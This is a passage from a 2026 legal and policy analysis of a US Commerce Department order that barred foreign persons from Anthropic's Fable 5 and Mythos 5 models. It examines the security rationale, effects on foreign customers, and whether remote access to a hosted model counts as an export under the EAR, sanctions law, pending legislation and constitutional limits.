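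How far American models lead matters as much as how long they lead. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). So there was a real advantage to deny foreign nationals that summer. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter against the order, went too far when he said there was "no possible national security argument" for it (Hendrix, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, 2026). He may well have been right that Chinese models could do the minor things Amazon had got out of Fable, but they could not do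 what Mythos did.

The security case is different for Fable 5, because an attacker gets only what its safeguards fail to block. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a weaker model, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. As long as Fable's safeguards hold, many attackers would do better with GLM-5.2. The case for restricting Fable therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that its safeguards fail badly, whereas the case for restricting Mythos 5 does not depend on such a failure.

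### What defenders do with the time

A few months' delay is valuable mainly because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. AISI calls this lag "preparation time". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an early Mythos model helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of those flaws.

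Delay is also becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October".

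All this strengthens the case for delay, but also the main objection to basing it on nationality. If the delay is meant to give defenders time to work, locking out foreign defenders wastes part of it. An American hospital, for example, may depend on code that a volunteer in Germany maintains. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that the order also shut out the Canadian government, which had gained access to Mythos shortly before.

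Defenders of the order can reply that the government can make exceptions, as it did on 26 June for the foreign employees of listed American institutions. This works much better for a large bank with lawyers than for the German volunteer, who has no employer on the list and would have to find someone to apply for a licence. Krikorian thinks that people who can sort and patch the flaws are the scarce resource. If he is right, excluding such volunteers could be a considerable loss. Exempting vetted maintainers abroad would prevent much of that loss, but the government would then have to check what people do, which a nationality rule is meant to avoid.

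Another objection is that a US-person restriction does nothing about misuse by Americans. One reply is that no rule stops everyone and that the FBI can deal with Americans. This is fair where the danger is a foreign intelligence service working in secret. It is weaker for a jailbreak, because an American who finds one can post it online, and the nationality of the original users then no longer matters. At the end of June, Anthropic and the government settled on improving the model's safeguards, which apply to everyone.

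### Did foreign customers turn elsewhere?

Critics also argued that the order would push foreign customers towards Chinese or home-grown models, and so weaken the American lead it was supposed to protect. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not build on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though he had a commercial interest in saying so because Cohere sells an alternative to American models. According to Granados Hernández, the Europeans had already announced their plan to rely less on American technology shortly before the order.

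Stamos, citing the security engineer Niels Provos, expected firms around the world to keep an open-weight model at least as a backup. He noted that Fable had been out for only a few days, so few firms had built anything critical on it, and that pulling an older, more widely used model would have brought down systems everywhere. But a firm can keep GLM-5.2 on a server as a backup and still pay for Anthropic's models.

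Graylin and Rosenwasser make the strongest claim that customers and developers moved. They write that the "market's reply came the next day", when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and that this and two other launches were responses to the order. The release date is uncertain, since Stamos, speaking on Tuesday 16 June, said that Z.ai had released the model that same day. On either date, Z.ai would have released GLM-5.2 anyway, because training a large model takes longer than the one to four days between the order and the release. Z.ai could still have adjusted the timing and advertising, and Graylin and Rosenwasser say that it marketed the model on the promise of borderless access.

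The Japanese laboratory Sakana is a better example of a response. It reportedly promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", a slogan that would have made little sense before June. The slogan shows that a competitor saw a selling point, but not that anyone bought the product for that reason. The source gives no sales or usage figures.

Graylin and Rosenwasser take their traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This growth began about a year and a half before the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser published less than three weeks after it. They don't compare the weeks before and after 12 June, which a test of the order's effect would require. OpenRouter's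 customers also shop around between models, so their choices are a poor guide to what a European bank or ministry does.

Price could explain much of the rise. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower prices gave companies a reason to leave US models well before US government policy did.

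The order clearly changed what people said about depending on American AI and may have changed some firms' plans for backups, but these figures can't show that it caused customers to switch providers. A second such order would probably do more damage, because nobody could then treat the first as an accident.

### China's own restrictions

Beijing has considered a similar step. In early July, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that officials had spent about a month discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered unreleased models too, according to the summary in China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) adds that officials discussed tougher penalties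 for stealing AI technology, and that concern about American models such as Mythos had motivated them. Alibaba also barred its own staff from using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

There is no sign that Beijing has adopted such limits, and Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November suggests that it hasn't, at least for that company. If it did, foreign customers and criminals outside China would lose the best open alternative, and an American restriction would remain effective against them for longer. Without Chinese models, the open-weight leader on Raschka's index is Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on 3 December, so the overall lead would be about six months instead of three. But China's own military and intelligence services, the users Lutnick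 put first in his letter, would keep their access to Chinese models.

Ergo also shows how narrow the June order was in another way. Amazon, whose report had set off the order, published Ergo's weights on 1 December for anyone in the world to download. On Raschka's index, Ergo scores at a level that Fable 5 had reached in June. The index measures general ability, and Ergo may well be worse at hacking. Still, the White House's voluntary testing framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A foreign person who needed a licence for Fable 5 in June can now download and keep an American model of similar general ability.

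## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The June order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Sending a copy of the weights to a customer in Toronto would clearly have been an export. But the company's customers use the models over the internet and receive only answers. If sending an answer to Toronto isn't an export, the order had no legal force against almost all the foreign users it shut out.

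Export control experts quoted in the Reuters story in Dawn said the regulations do not control remote access. Commerce did not respond to Reuters' questions about its authority, so most of the arguments on its side come from outside lawyers trying to work out what it might say.

### From the statute to the letter

ECRA gives Commerce the power to control exports, and BIS exercises it through the EAR. Anthropic needs a licence only if all of these are true:

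1. What it supplies is an item subject to the EAR, meaning a commodity, software or technology that none of the exclusions covers.
2. It exports the item, which includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States (a deemed export).
3. A published rule or a letter from BIS requires a licence for that export.

An is-informed letter can require a licence for an export that previously needed none, but it can't make something an export if it isn't one already. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody doubted then that a chip is an item or that shipping it abroad is an export, but both points are open to question for a hosted model. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item, or claimed that access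 to a model is an export.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts the letter covered: sending the models out of the United States or between foreign countries, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. None of these clearly includes answering a prompt. A lawyer willing to take a legal risk could have advised Anthropic to leave the service running while keeping the weights in the country and away from foreign staff.

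It was dangerous to act on the view that using a hosted model is not an export, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. His letter of 26 June suggests that he would have rejected that view, since he seems to have regarded access and export as the same thing. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as allowing trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5 and lifting the requirement for a licence to "export" it to them.

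The exemption is odd because the partners were American institutions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) clarified that a transmission from one US person to another inside the United States is not an export, so Anthropic had never needed a licence to serve the partners' American staff at their American offices.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

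Lutnick relied on one section of the EAR and one of ECRA. The EAR section, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers foreign military intelligence. Paragraph (a) requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant for a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country in two further groups, which include Iran and Cuba. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick used, lets BIS impose the requirement by letter if there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will be put to such a use or diverted to such a user, even if the exporter doesn't know about it.

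The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Other government intelligence agencies come under a different section. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items to support such an organisation. A GRU officer who used Mythos 5 would be covered because of who he works for. A criminal gang that used it to break into hospitals would not be covered unless it was working for one of these services. Officials' public case for the order, however, was about cyber attacks in general.

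Britain and Canada are not on the list of countries, so a bar on every foreign person needs another justification. The best available is the risk of diversion. A customer in London could share an account with someone in Moscow, and BIS doesn't have to wait for proof that this has happened. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. But the section allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", and it's hard to see all exports to everyone as specific. Commerce could reply that it named two specific models, but it would still have to explain why a Canadian hospital poses an unacceptable risk of supplying the GRU. Harvard Law Review also notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence end uses that the models made possible.

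The choice of § 744.22 also affected licence applicants, because BIS reviews all applications under that section with a presumption of denial, including those required by a letter. As the rule is written, an application to give a British engineer access would face the same presumption as one to supply Russian military intelligence.

The ECRA section, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, requires the President in subsection (a) to set up an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must include a public comment period. Subsection (b)(1), which Lutnick cited, requires the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to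 subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

Congress therefore allowed control by letter, but only for technology that this process has identified. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Kessler told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global.

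Kessler's answer works for § 744.22(b), which doesn't mention an interagency process. It works for § 4817 only if Commerce can point to an earlier identification broad enough to include these models. Section 4817 describes interim controls as one way of controlling technology that the interagency process has already identified. This wording weighs against the possible argument that "interim" controls are for the period before the process has finished.

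Sections 4817 and 744.22(b) apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so citing both doesn't help if using a hosted model is none of these. Each also has a weakness as the basis for a worldwide bar. Section 4817 isn't limited to military intelligence or to particular countries, so it could support such a bar, but Commerce seems to have skipped the process it requires. Section 744.22(b) requires no such process, but it supports a worldwide bar only if the risk of diversion is worldwide.

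### What the rules count as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes sending or taking an item out in any manner. Releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the country is also an export. This part of the definition expressly excludes object code, the form that the computer runs.

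Under *§ 734.15* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges these with a foreign person in speech or writing. When BIS adopted the definition in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one because such access by definition reveals nothing.

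Three commenters wanted the rule to state that only actual access counts. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. The statement most helpful to Anthropic is therefore only in BIS's explanation of the rule, and BIS could try to change its interpretation without amending the text. It would then have to explain why it was abandoning a position it had described as clear.

BIS has also considered cloud services several times. BIS (2009) advised a company that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It added that the provider therefore doesn't have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software is exported when foreign customers send data to a program on an American server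 and get processed data back without downloading the program.

The 2014 case is closer to Fable because the customer uses the provider's own program. But BIS was considering software that processes a customer's data, whereas a model can produce technical advice that the customer never had. BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". Still, Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which remain on the bureau's website.

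BIS wrote in 2016 that the EAR "do not control services as such", with narrow exceptions. One exception restricts Americans from knowingly helping with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons, even if they export nothing. In 2021 BIS extended the restrictions to Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services, as ECRA required. A control on activities would have suited Lutnick's stated worry better than a control on exports, because Commerce wouldn't have to show that answering a GRU officer's prompt is an export. But it would have applied only to help for such services, and would have given no basis for barring a user in Toronto. The published accounts of the letter do not mention the activity control.

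### Three people, three answers

The table shows how these rules apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's offices in California, a Canadian user in Toronto, and an Indian engineer in Seattle on a work visa who uses the model as a customer.

| | Engineer handling weights in California | User in Toronto | User in Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | The weights | Answers | Answers |
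| What would make it an export | A release or transfer of technology or source code | A transmission out of the United States | A release or transfer of technology or source code |
| Does the person receive the model? | Yes, if she opens or copies the files | No | No |
| Case for calling it an export | Strong | Weak for the model, arguable for some answers | Weak for the model, arguable for fewer answers |

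The government's case is strongest for the engineer in California. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. If her account lets her open the files but she never does, there is no release. But under the 2016 rule, a manager who gives her a password knowing that she will use it to open the weights needs the same authorisation as if he had given her the files.

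According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS decided in 2011 that a foreign employee does not receive a deemed export of customers' data just by maintaining a cloud company's servers. The opinion covers only customers' content, so it does not cover Anthropic's own weights. BIS also said that access to other controlled technology or software could still require a licence.

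A better argument for the engineer is that weights resemble object code, because they are numbers that a computer runs and nobody can read as instructions. If they count as object code, showing them to her in California is not a deemed export, although sending them to Toronto would still be an export. BIS seems to disagree, since in January 2025 it gave weights a control number of the type it uses for technology. It later abandoned that classification, so the question is less settled than the commentary suggests.

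Only the answer crosses the border to the user in Toronto. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, Anthropic has not exported the model to him, though it may have exported the answer, which is a separate item.

Nothing leaves the country when the engineer in Seattle uses the model, so only the deemed-export rule could apply to her. If Fable sent a compiled program to Toronto, that would be an export of software, but sending it to her in Seattle would not be, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The June order treated the two users alike, but the government has less authority over the one in Seattle. Harvard Law Review concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States who only use the models.

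Commerce's authority was therefore strongest over Anthropic's foreign staff who handled the weights. Those staff were also among the first people Commerce exempted, when it eased the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June.

### Does distillation make access a release?

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access amounts to a release because of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Under this argument, if a rival can copy a model this way, a provider that supplies enough answers is gradually supplying the model. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models.

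One problem is that an ordinary user doesn't distil the model. She could in theory save its answers and train another model on them, but BIS said that this kind of potential access was not a release. Harvard Law Review also compares distillation to recovering source code from object code. An engineer can sometimes do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make using a hosted model an export.

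The comparison doesn't settle the question, but Commerce would have to address it. The exclusion of object code is an express exception, so Commerce could argue that the drafters would have written one for model access too if they had wanted it. The exception also applies only inside the United States, so it doesn't cover the user in Toronto. Commerce would still need to show that the model's answers reveal its technology. Distillation may not show this, because a distilled copy has its own weights, which the copy's developer trained.

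The argument is more persuasive against a laboratory that has sent a model millions of prompts in order to copy it. Even if a court accepted the argument in that case, it would support a licence requirement only for that laboratory and its fronts, and would not make routine queries from other foreign users exports.

### Could the answers themselves be controlled?

Rozenshtein's theory avoids the question of whether the model has been transferred. The EAR control some equipment and software for cyber attacks, and "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use such items. If Mythos 5 gives a user in Toronto instructions for building a working attack tool, those instructions may be technology, and Anthropic has plainly transmitted them to a user who has read them.

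BIS's opinions give this some support. In 2009 the agency treated instructions and consulting as forms of technology when they are not publicly available, and in 2014 it accepted that a cloud service might export technology even though it exported no software. An American consultant who emailed the same instructions to Toronto might need a licence, and there is no obvious reason to exempt a company because a model wrote them.

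But the theory covers only some answers. A translation or a holiday plan is not technology for a controlled item, and neither is most computer code. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown quote the test differently, as information "necessary" or "required" for an item, but there must be an item under either wording. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify one. It required a licence for the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most something a user could potentially access.

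To justify restricting all access on the basis of some answers, Commerce would have to argue that it can't separate those answers from the rest in advance. Rozenshtein calls this a "prophylactic" justification, and it depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work. If they reliably block dangerous answers, this theory provides no basis for banning the rest. The argument is therefore stronger for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5, the model most people lost access to. It would best support a rule requiring a licence for defined kinds of hacking help, but the June letter was very different from such a rule.

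### The exception for published software

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in § 734.7, which takes published software and technology outside the EAR. Under the 2016 rule, software is published when its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example by posting it on a public website. One commenter called this a loophole, and BIS confirmed that published software is not subject to the EAR.

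The exception fits an open-weight model very well but fits Fable 5 badly, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy to pass on. Relying on the exception also conflicts with Anthropic's best point, that users receive no part of the model, because Anthropic can hardly have published to users something they never received. The exception may still protect individual answers that only repeat public information.

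BIS has limited this exception before, by keeping certain published encryption software subject to export controls. It could presumably try to do the same for model weights, but it would have to change the rule, and any weights already on the internet would stay there.

### The abandoned control on weights

The Biden administration had tried BIS's usual method, which is to describe an item in an entry on its control list and assign it an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put at roughly double the training computation of the most advanced models at the time. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability.

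The entry required a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS was worried that companies would get around narrower controls through foreign subsidiaries, and that anyone who copied the weights could send them anywhere at once. The concern was again diversion, but this time BIS allowed exceptions. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could generally receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside a group of restricted countries. For companies based anywhere else, BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

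The rule also exempted published weights, and any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. As open models improved, the control would have stopped applying to older closed models. The rule did cover an open model that a company had improved in private, once the extra training passed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. The June order had no comparable limits, and stayed in force until Commerce chose to change it.

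Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding it, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement. When Commerce wanted to act against Fable and Mythos thirteen months later, it had no usable list entry for them and sent a letter instead.

Even if the entry had survived, it would not have given Commerce what it wanted in June, because it controlled weights and Anthropic's foreign customers did not receive any. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could now publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government. That would be fairer than a private letter to one company, and it would settle whether a model is a controlled item, but not whether using one over the internet is an export. The House of Representatives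 evidently thought this needed new legislation, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

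## Other legal authorities and constitutional limits

If answering a prompt is not an export, the government needs another legal basis for barring foreign users from a hosted model. The table shows how five possible bases would apply to the user in Toronto and to the Indian engineer in Seattle who uses the model as a customer.

| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Could it bar the user in Toronto? | Could it bar the engineer in Seattle? |
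|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under emergency powers | Available, but would need a new order | Possibly | Possibly |
| 2019 order on technology from foreign adversaries | In force | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Through the House but not the Senate | Yes, once BIS wrote the rules | Yes, once BIS wrote the rules |
| November 2026 rule on AI chips | In force | No | No |
| Voluntary review before release | In operation, with unpublished terms | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |

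### Emergency economic powers

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the government can restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain "cloud-based services". The Treasury could therefore restrict access to a model without arguing, as Commerce does, that a customer who receives only the model's answers has received the model itself. A sanctions order could forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU and its fronts. An order against all foreigners would be harder to defend, because it would cover customers, such as a hospital in Toronto, that are not part of any foreign threat.

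IEEPA also has a limit that the EAR lack. Under the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, the President may not use the statute to regulate the export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, whatever the medium. The statute's examples include publications, films and news wire feeds. According to Harvard Law Review, both Fable and its answers arguably qualify.

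In its sanctions regulations, the Treasury interprets the exemption as covering only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction. Under that interpretation, Fable's answers are not protected, because the model writes each one after the customer asks for it. The exemption more plausibly covers the model's weights, which are already finished, but Anthropic's customers never receive them.

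A court might not accept the Treasury's reading. In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to try to ban the video app TikTok, arguing that it was regulating only business transactions. Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, DC, found that the ban probably violated the Berman Amendment because it indirectly regulated what users sent each other. But TikTok carried videos that people had already made, so the case is weak evidence of how a judge would treat text that a model composes on request.

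The TikTok ban relied on an emergency that Trump had declared in 2019, in Executive Order 13873 on the information technology supply chain. According to Harvard Law Review, that order is an even worse fit than the EAR for limiting access to Fable. The order is aimed at technology entering the United States from foreign adversaries, so it could support a ban on Americans using a Chinese model. Fable is an American product going abroad, and the order could not support a ban on Canadians using it.

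### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would remove most of the difficulty over the word "export" by letting BIS control and license "remote access" in its own right. The bill defines this as a foreign person's access to an item, over the internet or another network, from a different location. The Commerce Secretary would also have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

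That definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad. It would cover the engineer in Seattle, whom the present rules barely reach, as well as the user in Toronto, because both are foreign persons using an item on a server somewhere else. The definition also includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", which would push providers to find out who their users are, but the bill does not lower the standard of intent for a criminal conviction.

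The sponsors were mainly concerned with chips. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, quotes them on Chinese companies that train models on American chips in other countries, but concludes that the wording could cover a much wider range of items. Weights on an American server are probably software or technology, so BIS could make a good case that using a hosted model is remote access to them. BIS would first have to issue regulations on which items need a licence and who needs one.

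The Senate's version also refers to access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations. That wording fits a company renting chips to build a model better than it fits someone prompting a finished one.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker still listed it there in June. No later Senate action is known. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it, alone or as part of a larger bill.

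The case for the bill makes the June order harder to defend. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners remotely use controlled American chips to train models. No one disputes that advanced chips are controlled items. If BIS needs a new law to license remote use of a chip, it is hard to see how it already had the power to license remote use of a model. A court would not have to accept the supporters' view of existing law, though, and Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

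### Controlling remote use through the chips

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security began to regulate some remote use of chips without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) keeps the existing definition of an export but requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The export is still the shipment of the chip, and the remote customer matters only because of what the exporter knows about the chip's future use.

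The condition still applies after the chip is delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre abroad needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original sale. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.

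The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That was legal at the time, but a data centre would now need a licence to provide that much computing power to such a company.

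This method works only if someone exports a chip, but Anthropic can serve users worldwide from chips in the United States. Tan writes that BIS has limited tools for restricting remote use of those chips. He also warns that closing off foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese firms to rent computing power in the United States instead. The November rule does not prevent this, but the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS block it.

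The rule could still affect some use of models, because it covers indirect access to computing power and BIS cites running advanced models, as well as training them, as a reason for it. A Chinese-owned company that ran an American model very heavily on servers in Malaysia might therefore come under it. But the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, so it would not affect an ordinary user in Toronto or a Chinese student in Boston with a personal account.

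The same rule formally removed the classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position on cloud services. BIS did not use the rule to state that using a hosted model is an export, though the rule was an obvious place to do so if BIS now holds that view.

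### The voluntary route

The government can also ask developers to cooperate. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a scheme in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the review can last up to 30 days and focuses on hacking abilities and other national security concerns. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but has not published it.

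An agreement with a developer can restrict access without treating that access as an export, and it can exclude Americans too. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a statement describing them as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The wording leaves it unclear whether officials chose the partners, approved them or only learned their names. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

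The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the scheme is effectively a licensing system. It calls the June action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a little overstated, because the disclaimer prevents the order's own section from being read as authorising such a requirement but does not change Commerce's powers under ECRA. Those powers also make the scheme less voluntary than it looks, as Kessler's July testimony implied.

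The Constitution limits such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A developer could try to extend that principle to its own model, but a court would have to accept that releasing a model is a form of speech. The developer would also have to show that it agreed because of a threat, not because of its own judgement or a wish for good relations. Companies that want the government as a customer have little reason to make this argument.

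Very little is known about how the framework treats foreigners. OpenAI's statement, as the Center quotes it, contains no nationality test. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The framework could contain an undisclosed US-person restriction, or it could not address nationality at all.

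### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and challenged the rules under the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him 2–1. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and did not require officials to defend a refusal in court.

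Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that courts should consider what the code does when a computer runs it, and that national security interests can outweigh the interest in speech.

Neither case settled the question. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. A challenger can cite the reasoning in both decisions, but no court has to follow the *Bernstein* opinion.

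They would also help more with some parts of a model than with others. Nobody reads weights the way engineers read source code, so it is harder to say what ideas weights express. A model's answers are ordinary text, but no person wrote them, which makes it difficult to treat them as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. That right may be a better basis for challenging the June order than any right of Anthropic's own, since American users also lost access.

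If the First Amendment applies, the June order had much the same faults as the encryption rules. Lutnick imposed it by private letter, and anyone who applied for a licence faced a presumption of denial. The government's best answer is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes. A ban on helping GRU officers break into networks would be similar. However, the law in *Holder* covered only organisations that the government had listed, whereas the June order covered every foreigner and every kind of question.

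Foreigners abroad can't make these arguments themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The engineer in Seattle could sue in her own name, but the user in Toronto would need Anthropic or an American customer to sue.

### Equal protection

She could also argue that the government is discriminating against her as a non-citizen. The Constitution protects non-citizens inside the United States from unequal treatment, but courts are much more lenient with federal rules than with state rules, because immigration and foreign affairs are federal responsibilities. *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976) concerned a law that denied part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to non-citizens unless they were permanent residents who had lived in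 the country for five years. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, asking only whether the eligibility rule was reasonable.

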